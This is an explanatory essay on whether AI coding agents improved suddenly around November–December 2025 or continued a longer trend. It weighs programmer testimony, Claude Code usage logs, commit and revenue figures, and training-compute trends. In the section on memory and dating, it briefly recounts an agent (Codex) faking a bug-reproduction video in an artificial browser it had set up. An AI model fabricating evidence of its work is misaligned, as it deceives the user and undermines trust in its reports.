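# Did AI agents improve suddenly in late 2025, or continue an older trend?

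## The dispute and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies promoted agents throughout 2025, above all for writing software, but by December commentators were already calling the year a bust, according to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*. But that same winter, many programmers came to believe that agents which had barely worked in the autumn could now finish long and difficult jobs. People who follow AI progress disagree about whether agents improved suddenly then or had been improving at much the same pace for years.

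The sharp-break reading is that agent performance changed abruptly around November and December 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Simon Willison (2026) copied to his weblog. If Karpathy is right, someone extrapolating from the agents of mid-2025 would have underestimated those of early 2026, and forecasts based on the older record need redoing.

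On the smooth-trend reading, the gains of late 2025 continue a steady trend that began with the deep learning of the 2010s (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes this view. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that behind the swings in public mood, there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do over a decade. If so, the main thing to explain about late 2025 is the reaction. But Amodei also thinks AI-written code is already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, which should eventually make the trend steeper.

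### Agents, harnesses and models

The language model inside an agent only produces text. It can write a request to open a file or run a test, but the harness, which is the software around the model, has to carry it out. The Decoder describes a cycle that almost all agents share. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing rules, the user's request and the history so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The harness carries out any such request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer. An agent repairing a bug might repeat this cycle dozens of times as it reads the error report, searches the code, edits a file, runs the tests and edits again after reading the failures. The prompt grows on every round, and a model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so a good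 harness also condenses old material and keeps progress notes in files for later sessions.

Definitions vary slightly between sources. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer fixed the steps beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, which is roughly what programmers call a harness.

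The model and the harness can each improve without the other, which complicates any claim that "agents" got better. In *November Inflection*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) identifies the key event as Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". A gain from the harness would show up in full in a test that lets each company use its own harness, but not in a test that runs every model in one standard harness.

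A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses real problem reports from public software projects and runs automated tests to check whether the agent's repairs work. Scores on such a benchmark cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they must flatten near the top however fast the models improve.

The frontier is the best performance that any released model has reached up to a given date. It never falls, and it rises only when somebody releases a better model. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reanalyses a study in which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tested 28 models and classed only 15 of them as state of the art. A chart of the frontier therefore rises in steps, and one large step is weak evidence of a break in the trend until one knows how large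 the steps usually are.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker (often automatic) scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits coding because it is easy to score a program by running its tests. Developers used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats that date as the start of a separate series. The Decoder argues that agents developed through reasoning models, without a single launch. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, could already examine a picture, search the web, write code to zoom in, search again and then answer, planning the steps itself.

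### Linear axes, logarithmic axes and doubling time

Suppose that every six months someone measures the longest task the best agent can finish, in the minutes a skilled person would need for it, and gets 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. These numbers are invented, but METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds in half of its attempts, is a similar measure.

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. If one centimetre stands for ten minutes, the points lie at heights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 centimetres. Each reading is double the one before, but most people would say that something happened around the fifth, because the first four points are in the bottom quarter of the chart and the last is half the chart's height above the fifth. If we add two more readings, 640 and 1,280 minutes, and shrink the chart to its old height, the points lie at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2,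 4, 8, 16 and 32 centimetres, and the apparent take-off comes a year later.

On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios. Give every doubling five centimetres and the original six points lie at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 centimetres, on a straight line. Growth by a constant ratio is exponential growth, and it always gives a straight line on this kind of axis. The steepness of the line fixes the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double:

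doubling time = elapsed time × log 2 ÷ log (last value ÷ first value)

A rise from 10 to 320 in 30 months is a factor of 32, or five doublings, so the doubling time is six months. METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

### Four claims under one name

Programmers and commentators who call late 2025 an "inflection point" mean at least four different things: a level jump, a slope change, a threshold crossing, or a change in how people use the systems. Any one of these can happen without the others.

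A level jump is a one-off rise above the trend line, after which the old rate of progress resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate itself. Epidemiologists separate the two routinely when they ask whether a new policy worked, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation:

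Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the outcome (for exponential growth, its logarithm), T is time, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old rate of progress is β₁, the level jump is β₂ and the slope change is β₃. For β₂ to equal the jump on the day itself, one has to count the T in the last term from the event. Applied to the invented series, with the break between the third and fourth readings, the possibilities look like this:

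| Minutes, every six months | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Level jump (one extra doubling) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
| Slope change (doubling time falls to three months) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 |

After a level jump, frontier models would sit a constant distance above the extended old trend line on a logarithmic axis, whereas after a slope change that distance would keep growing. At the fourth reading, both patterns give the same number. An observer in January 2026 was at about that point and could not have told a level jump from a slope change, or either from an unusually good batch of releases.

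Lopez Bernal and colleagues attach two conditions to the method that are awkward for the AI case. Their worked example is Italy's smoking ban of 10 January 2005, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11 per cent. They had 59 monthly counts and a date set by law. METR's data on the AI frontier have only 15 points between February 2019 and November 2025, and no law sets the date of the supposed change. They also say the analyst should use knowledge of the mechanism to decide the expected shape in advance, because choosing whichever shape fits best makes it more likely that chance fluctuations will be mistaken for an effect. An analyst of AI progress who also picks the date from the data runs a larger risk of the same error.

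A threshold crossing is the point at which steadily improving performance becomes good enough for a given use. Willison (2026) claimed this in early January, writing that the models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". It requires no break in the models. In the "no break" row of the table, a person whose jobs take an hour finds the agent useless at the third reading and useful at the fourth, while a person with four-hour jobs waits another year. If the change was a threshold crossing, the frontier trend should be unbroken, success on tasks of one particular difficulty should rise steeply, and people doing harder or easier work should name different dates for the change. Willison's claim is compatible with everything Amodei says about the trend. Karpathy's may be too, since "basically work" is a judgement about usefulness, but he also says the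 new models have markedly higher quality and tenacity, which sounds more like a level jump.

The remaining claim is that people changed how they used agents. Fowler notes that the Christmas break gave programmers who were usually too busy to try the new models a couple of weeks to do so. If a change in use explains most of the apparent jump, then usage, spending and the share of code that agents write should all rise steeply, while the score of any given model in a given harness stays the same. The rise should follow the timing of the break more closely than the models' release dates, and people who had worked with agents throughout 2025 should report less of a shock than newcomers.

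### The meaning in calculus

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, or the reverse, so its second derivative changes sign. An exponential curve has no inflection point because its second derivative is positive everywhere. An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) has one, halfway up, where growth is fastest and starts to slow. If AI passed an inflection point on an S-curve in 2025 in this strict sense, its progress has begun to level off, which is nearly the opposite of what the programmers meant.

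Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, using data up to 19 November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025. They offered the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and did not claim to have refuted exponential growth. Later measurements have gone against the fit. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so theirs implied that the horizon would level off at a few hours. The website Globaia, relaying METR's figures, gives roughly 17 hours for April 2026, though METR treats anything above 16 hours as less reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a hostile reply to people who rely on S-curve arguments, grants that no process grows for ever, but that does not show when growth will flatten.

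An S-curve has no inflection point when drawn on a logarithmic vertical axis, because it bends downwards along its whole length.

### The candidate dates

Four dates are in dispute. The earliest is about 2010 to 2012, when the trend began under the smooth-trend reading. In 2012, a neural network running on graphics chips won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Agents built on language models did not exist then, and METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019. A trend going back to 2012 therefore has to be in something else, such as computing power, and those who argue for it need a further argument to connect it to agents.

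The next candidate is 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also finds that METR's time horizon began growing faster in October 2024, and it links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A slope change in 2024 would fit neither side's account well, because progress would not have been one steady trend since the early 2010s, and the break would have come a year or more before most programmers noticed anything.

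Those who hold the sharp-break reading date the break to November and December 2025, but they do not quite agree on which models made the difference. Willison's January post and Fowler's article both pair Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and date both to November, but OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Elsewhere, Willison names GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2. Google also released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the next day. With so many releases in about four weeks, several ordinary steps of the staircase could have looked like one large step.

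Spring 2026 is the latest candidate for a sudden improvement. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. This count reflects what people did with a model, so a threshold crossing or a rush of new users could have caused the increase as easily as a jump in the frontier.

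## What programmers and usage records showed in the winter of 2025–26

The evidence for a sudden improvement comes mostly from people who used coding agents before and after the supposed break and changed their minds. Karpathy did so within three months. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work", and that people should expect a decade of agents, not a year of them. In November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he did about 80 per cent of his coding by hand and left the rest to agents. In December the proportions swapped. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades of programming, and thought that agents, particularly Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In the February post that Willison copied, he adds that the change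 happened specifically in December, not gradually.

This is good testimony because the same person did the same kind of work a few weeks apart and had publicly committed himself to the opposite view. But his October complaint was about agents in general, which he said had no functioning memory and could not reliably handle complex computer tasks, while his later praise was for writing code. He was also already giving agents a fifth of his coding in November, so "basically didn't work" exaggerates even his own experience. He remained critical, reporting that the models build on wrong assumptions without checking them and sometimes write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He benefited mainly from being able to take on projects he would otherwise have skipped, and less from speed.

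Many other programmers described similar experiences, and Willison collects some of their accounts in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*. Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the New York Times that Claude Code had always been helpful but suddenly got much better in November. He did a data-conversion job for a friend that he would once have charged $350,000 for. Max Woolf, until then a sceptic, judged Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better at coding than models only months older. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, had thought the tools were garbage every time he tried them over two years, but then used Claude Code to build a polished lighting application for an audience of three people in a few days. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, did not realise at the time that the code he wrote by hand in late 2025 would be his last,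 after almost four decades of programming.

Some of these people are better placed than others to say whether the change was sudden. Ashworth tried the agents only occasionally, and someone who tries them twice a year sees six months of progress at once, however smooth it was. Ford already used Claude Code, so his account is better evidence on this question. Several of them wrote in February or later, when Opus 4.6 was out, and may have been comparing the autumn agents with something newer than the November models. Willison also used the same tag for Donald Knuth's delight that Claude had solved an open problem of his, but that was Opus 4.6, then about three weeks old. And a collection of posts about an inflection point naturally leaves out people who didn't see one.

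### The gap between release and reaction

Willison at first noticed no clear difference between Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5, although experienced users should have felt the jump immediately if the November models caused it by themselves. He had a preview of Opus 4.5 over the weekend before its release on 24 November, and it did most of the work on a new version of his sqlite-utils software, changing 39 files in two days. The preview expired on the Sunday evening with a few jobs left. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports that he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". He thought Opus 4.5 was clearly excellent, but he could not say that his jobs had revealed a meaningful difference between the two models. He had also run out of tasks just beyond the best models' abilities, and only such tasks would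 have shown a difference. He did not write that the November models had tipped across an "invisible capability line" until six weeks later.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noticed a similar delay. He had used coding agents extensively for six to nine months, and in *Claude Code Hits Different* he describes a meaningful jump over the previous few weeks. The timing puzzled him because the jump seemed to come at least weeks after Claude Code had received the new model. He suspected that a small change to the product had led to large gains, "real (or perceived)".

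Lambert does not say what changed. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it also cut the price by 66 per cent, ended the usage caps specific to Opus, and added automatic summarising of long conversations to the Claude app, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Is the Best Model Available*. These changes came with the model, so they cannot explain a delay of several weeks, but they may help to explain why the model felt like a leap. Willison gives prices per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one) of $75 for the previous Opus, $15 for Sonnet 4.5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Plenty of programmers had probably kept to Sonnet because Opus cost five times as much. They were moving to a more expensive class of model as well as a newer one, so the improvement they noticed would be larger than the improvement in the best available models.

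The Christmas holiday, which Fowler also mentions, explains the delay more easily. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, recalls that he and many others used the break to try the new agents, and that some of them got over-excited. Over the holiday he built a slow, insecure version of JavaScript that nobody needed, and he has since retired quite a few of his other projects. He still thinks the improvement was real. By his account, coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" in November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning for code, but the change took a little while to become clear.

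That is a milder claim than Karpathy's. If an agent's success rate on someone's daily jobs rises from 60 to 80 per cent, that person has half as many failures to repair, which might be enough to change a habit without any break in the underlying trend. The effect would also last beyond the holiday. Willison shows the GitHub activity of Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify and the kind of busy person who needs a break to try new tools. His activity was light and scattered through the autumn, picked up in December and stayed up in January and February. Free time can explain why people tried the agents in late December, but not why they kept using them once they were back at work.

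Opinion also spread from person to person, so the accounts are not fully independent. Ashworth says he tried the tools again because he had heard that they were changing programming, and Fowler's article takes its central sentence from Willison's January post. Still, hearsay seems to explain when people tried the tools better than it explains what they found, because whether Ashworth's lighting application works does not depend on what he had heard.

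Some programmers saw little improvement. One tried to build a note-taking application from scratch with Opus 4.5, once from a detailed specification with a step-by-step plan and once from a bare list of features, and saw basically no change since August. This programmer suspected that the enthusiasts were all doing a narrow range of tasks, while everyone else blamed their own lack of skill and kept quiet. Another, who works on a million lines of existing code, replied that Opus 4.5 was a clear step up. It had converted about 2,000 lines of tests to a new format with little guidance, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had left more bugs, and the programmer now thought it worth giving agents 80 to 90 per cent of code changes. Programmers also disagreed about which kind of work agents had become good at. Lambert found them much easier to use on new projects than on large existing ones.

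They disagree about the date too. In an online discussion of Willison's May talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, one participant wondered how much of the inflection point was marketing, since models newer than Opus 4.5 still struggled to write a game. Another said that security researchers had seen a big inflection in spring 2026. If the change came from crossing a threshold, its date should vary like this with the kind of work.

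People's memories are also unreliable for distinguishing October from December. Dan Luu, a programmer who has used AI heavily since November, gives mixed evidence about the agents' quality. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he recalls asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It produced a convincing video of the bug appearing, recorded in an artificial browser it had set up to fake the result. He says, without irony, that this impressed him enough to use agents more and more over the following months, although he still found models bad at writing tests in June 2026. He places the episode in the middle of 2025 and thinks the model was GPT-5.0 or 5.1, but OpenAI did not announce GPT-5.1 until 12 November. Willison and Fowler make a smaller dating error when they put GPT-5.2 in November.

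### How long Claude Code works without stopping

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage logs to track the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts on an instruction until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

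Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in the middle of that period, but the line does not jump there. The company argues that if autonomy depended only on the model's ability, each launch should produce a sharp rise. It suggests that users gradually came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, while the product also improved. Other figures in the study fit this explanation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users, which suggests that they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

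This is the strongest single record against a sudden change in how people used agents that winter, but it is weaker evidence about what the agents could do. A better model may shorten turns by finishing the same job sooner, or lengthen them because users give it bigger jobs. If a much better model arrived on 24 November and users took six weeks to trust it, turn length would still rise smoothly. Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If that is right, turn length depends largely on the user's caution, and a jump in ability might not change it.

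The study's one direct measure of results comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The gain is large, but the two endpoints are equally consistent with steady improvement and a sudden jump in the last week of November.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, but a change in the mix of users could explain this without the agents having got worse. Anthropic notes that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If one in a thousand turns by established users lasts more than 45 minutes, and newcomers add an equal number of turns, none of them that long, then only one turn in two thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile falls even though established users work as before.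 Anthropic also suggests that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, an AI engineering newsletter, interprets the same chart as a dip when many new users arrived, followed by a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released. That rebound would be the only movement in the series to follow a release, but it came when the mix of users was changing fastest.

### Agent-written commits

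A commit is a saved set of changes to a software project, and GitHub is a site where programmers store and publish them. Claude Code marks the commits it helps to write unless the user turns the setting off, so anyone can search for them. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports about 180,000 Claude Code commits out of 27.7 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 29 September 2025, and 2.6 million out of 57.8 million in the week of 16 March 2026. Claude Code commits therefore rose fourteenfold in 24 weeks, doubling about every six weeks.

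Two points cannot show when the pace changed, but there are figures for the time between them. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share at 4 per cent on 5 February. Amplifying, which tracks Claude Code's growth, reports that Anthropic said this was double the previous month's share.

| Date | Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits | From |
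|---|---|---|
| Week of 29 September 2025 | 0.7% | AI Focus |
| Early January 2026 | about 2% | implied by Amplifying |
| 5 February 2026 | 4% | O'Laughlin and colleagues |
| Week of 16 March 2026 | 4.5% | AI Focus |

If these figures are comparable, the share doubled about every nine weeks in the autumn, doubled again in about four weeks around January, and then grew slowly. The fastest growth came more than a month after the release of Opus 4.5 and just after the holiday. O'Laughlin and colleagues projected from the early February figure that the share would exceed 20 per cent by the end of 2026, but it rose by only half a percentage point in the nearly six weeks that followed. The growth rate for any single interval is uncertain, though, because the figures are rounded and may come from different search methods.

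Weekly public commits grew by 30 million between September and March, but commits marked as Claude Code's account for only 2.4 million of that increase. Either most agent-written commits carry no mark, or something besides agents also raised the total.

The number of commits attributed to an AI agent depends heavily on how researchers search for them. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of public code running to October 2025. They found 28,154 commits by looking for Claude Code's own account. When they also searched commit messages for its signature, they found 850,157, about thirty times as many, and they treat even this as a lower bound. They found only 843 Codex commits in the same archive, yet Codex is the largest agent by pull requests, which are changes that someone proposes for a project's maintainers to accept. A count of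 commits therefore misses nearly all the work done with Codex, and it will rise if programmers merely switch from Codex to Claude Code.

The counts also differ in scale. In their April 2026 data, Khosravani and Mockus find a little over 320,000 commits a month from all the agents they can detect, while the AI Focus figure for Claude Code alone works out to about 11 million. Khosravani and Mockus remove copied projects before counting, which may explain some of the difference.

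Researchers have also measured the spread of agents by counting the projects that show any trace of one. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 per cent of GitHub projects showed such traces in mid-October 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 128,018 projects and put the share at 22 to 29 per cent on 21 February 2026. They date the start of rapid growth to March 2025. If the share was close to zero then, it rose by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points a month until October and by about 1.7 to 2.3 points a month afterwards. On this measure, adoption did not speed up over the winter and may have slowed a little.

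The two measures can both be right if projects that already used agents began giving them much more of the work. A companion study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), applied the same search rules to projects created after 29 August 2025. Adoption was more than twice as high as in the older projects, and agents contributed to a larger share of the commits. But the study compares new projects with old ones, and programmers find it easier to start a project with an agent than to bring one into established code. The comparison also can't be used to determine in which month anything changed.

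### Revenue and the mix of companies

In a February 2026 announcement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Code's run rate, which is revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a full year, had passed $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the beginning of the year. The product had been open to the public since May 2025, so its run rate grew by at least as much in six weeks as in the seven months before, which again puts the surge in January. The number of weekly users had also doubled since 1 January, so revenue per user cannot have changed much, and most of the growth came from new customers.

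Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold. This rising growth rate looks like a slope change. Todd likes revenue as a measure because customers are unlikely to keep paying more for something that hasn't become more useful to them.

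He points out, however, that OpenAI has been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by about 10 times. The total can then speed up even if neither company does. The growth of the total is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by each company's share of revenue at the start of the year:

growth of total = 10 × s + 3.5 × (1 − s)

Here s is Anthropic's share, and 3.5 is the middle of Todd's range for OpenAI. Because Anthropic grows faster, s rises every year and pulls the average up. With invented starting revenues of 100 and 10, the result looks like this:

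| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower company (3.5 times a year) | 100 | 350 | 1,225 | 4,288 | 15,006 |
| Faster company (10 times a year) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 110 | 450 | 2,225 | 14,288 | 115,006 |
| Growth of total | | 4.1× | 4.9× | 6.4× | 8.0× |

Each company's revenue is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but their total curves upwards. The total can never grow faster than the faster-growing company.

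This effect does not seem large enough to explain all of the acceleration in Todd's figures. Under the formula, the total grows 4.7 times in 2025 if Anthropic started that year with about 18 per cent of revenue. It would then have ended the year with about 39 per cent, and the total should grow about 6.1 times in 2026. Setting OpenAI's rate at 3 or 4 instead of 3.5 gives a result between 5.5 and 6.6, still short of 8. Anthropic's own growth also sped up. Todd says its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means that it tripled in a quarter. He doubts that this can last, because there is too little computing power to serve the demand. Slashdot's *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* reports a similar view from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose model also has Anthropic adding more revenue each quarter than OpenAI by then.

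Spending at one company did accelerate in the first months of 2026. Together with the commit figures, this supports the claim that people changed how they used agents around the turn of the year. But a change in use probably doesn't explain everything. If it did, people who had worked with agents all year should have been less surprised than newcomers, and Lambert, who had, was among the most surprised.

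These records can't show when the models became more capable. A commit or payment appears in them only after someone decides to use an agent, and that decision depends on price, spare time, trust and what colleagues say, as well as on the model. Finding out when the models themselves improved requires giving old and new models the same tasks under the same conditions. Of the evidence here, Willison's expired preview comes closest to that, but it covered only a few leftover jobs on one Sunday evening.

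## Growth in computing power and training efficiency since 2010

The case for a smooth trend rests mainly on the resources used to train models, which researchers have measured for much longer than anyone has used agents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei bases his claim of a smooth increase on scaling laws, the measured relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. As developers add computing power and training tasks, he writes, AI gets "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he writes that there is more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws.

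If computing power, the main input, has grown by about the same factor every year, and ability depends on it predictably, then anyone who reports a jump in November 2025 has to explain what caused the jump. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which it later extended back to 1959, found that the field's booms and busts had little effect on growth in the computing power behind its systems.

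But Amodei no longer thinks the smooth trend has continued to the present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI "has been advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. That sounds like a change in slope, but about half a year later than the one programmers reported.

### How researchers estimate training compute

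Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. One way to estimate it is to count them. Each of a language model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token of text. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all:

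training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens, to take invented numbers, needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The other way is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips reach, and OpenAI usually assumed a third. It tried both methods on AlexNet, the network that won the image-recognition contest of 2012. For the counting method, AlexNet went through 1.2 million pictures 90 times, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per picture, and multiplying by six gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. For the hardware method, its makers reported that training took five to six days on two graphics chips. At 1.58 trillion operations a second each and a third utilisation, that comes to about 5.0 × 10¹⁷. The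 methods agreed less well for a later system that searched for good network designs, where the hardware method gave a figure about 40 per cent higher than counting did. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

Errors of that size hardly matter over a decade in which compute grew more than a millionfold, but they make it impossible to date anything to a particular month. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of two equals about five months of growth, so a June model whose compute estimate was double the true figure would look like a November model. AI companies also rarely publish the numbers needed to apply either formula to their best models.

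### A steady trend that begins with a break

OpenAI found that the compute used for prominent AI results doubled every 3.4 months from 2012, or grew about tenfold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about that often. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) analyzed 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and also found two very different growth rates, though their later rate was slower than OpenAI's. Most recently, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times.

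| Period | Systems | Doubling time | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012 | Older headline results | about 2 years | OpenAI |
| 2012–2018 | Prominent results that used a lot of compute | 3.4 months | OpenAI |
| 1952–2010 | Milestone systems | 21.3 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2010–2022 | Milestone systems, without the largest | 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| 2015–2022 | The largest milestone systems | 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
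| Since 2020 | Frontier language models | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |

Whether growth in training compute looks like a trend or a break depends on where the chart begins. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie roughly along a straight line if the chart starts in 2010, but the line bends sharply upwards around 2010 if it starts in 1952. Compute would have grown about 110-fold between 2010 and 2022 at the old rate, but grew about 40-million-fold at the new one. The smooth trend therefore followed an inflection, in the programmers' sense of the word.

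The date of that break is also uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump at the transition to the deep learning era, and moving the era's start from 2010 to 2012 changes their doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. They had almost sixty years of data from before a nearly fourfold change of pace and about ten years from after it, yet could not date the change to within two years. Nobody, then, could have dated a change in agents' rate of improvement to one particular month from a few months of results.

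Within the modern era, too, the estimated growth rate depends on the years chosen. Alex Lyzhov extended OpenAI's data past 2018 and concluded that growth had stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double. His evidence was that GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues reconcile this with OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months by treating the largest systems as a separate group. On their account, there was a one-time jump in late 2015, when large companies began to train systems with about a hundred times the usual compute. The compute used for those systems then grew more slowly than the compute used for other systems.

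That is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues chose the group's members by eye and set the numerical cut-off afterwards. They acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations. Their list of systems that set a new record for compute is the closest equivalent to a frontier series, and its growth after 2015 depends heavily on two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The doubling time is about a year if the list includes them, and close to that of the early 2010s if it doesn't.

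Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in computing power since 2010 to higher spending. Its *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters of chips as probably the main factor since 2018, with longer training runs and faster chips also contributing. OpenAI also describes the use of more chips in the earlier years, but divides the growth into stages. Few researchers used graphics chips before 2012. From 2012 to 2014 they typically used one to eight at a time, and from 2014 ten to a hundred. From 2016, new ways of dividing the work made still larger numbers worthwhile. Each stage depended on a particular technical advance, but together the stages look like steady growth.

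Sales of AI chips show no surge around the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, and the runs do not get longer, each year's largest run uses twice as big a share of the new chips as the last, which cannot continue indefinitely. OpenAI warned in 2018 that past growth could not show how long the trend would last, and the tenfold annual growth it reported has since fallen by about half.

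### Steady refinement or a few large innovations

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. Researchers measure this as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new training method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, its gain is 10. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling roughly every eight months. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that pace (2.8-fold a year) makes effective compute grow about fourteenfold a year. This supports the view that agents improved along a smooth trend, if efficiency accumulates from many small improvements.

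In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain and could not attribute most of it to small improvements. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessors, rather than the 21.7 times implied by multiplying the individual gains.

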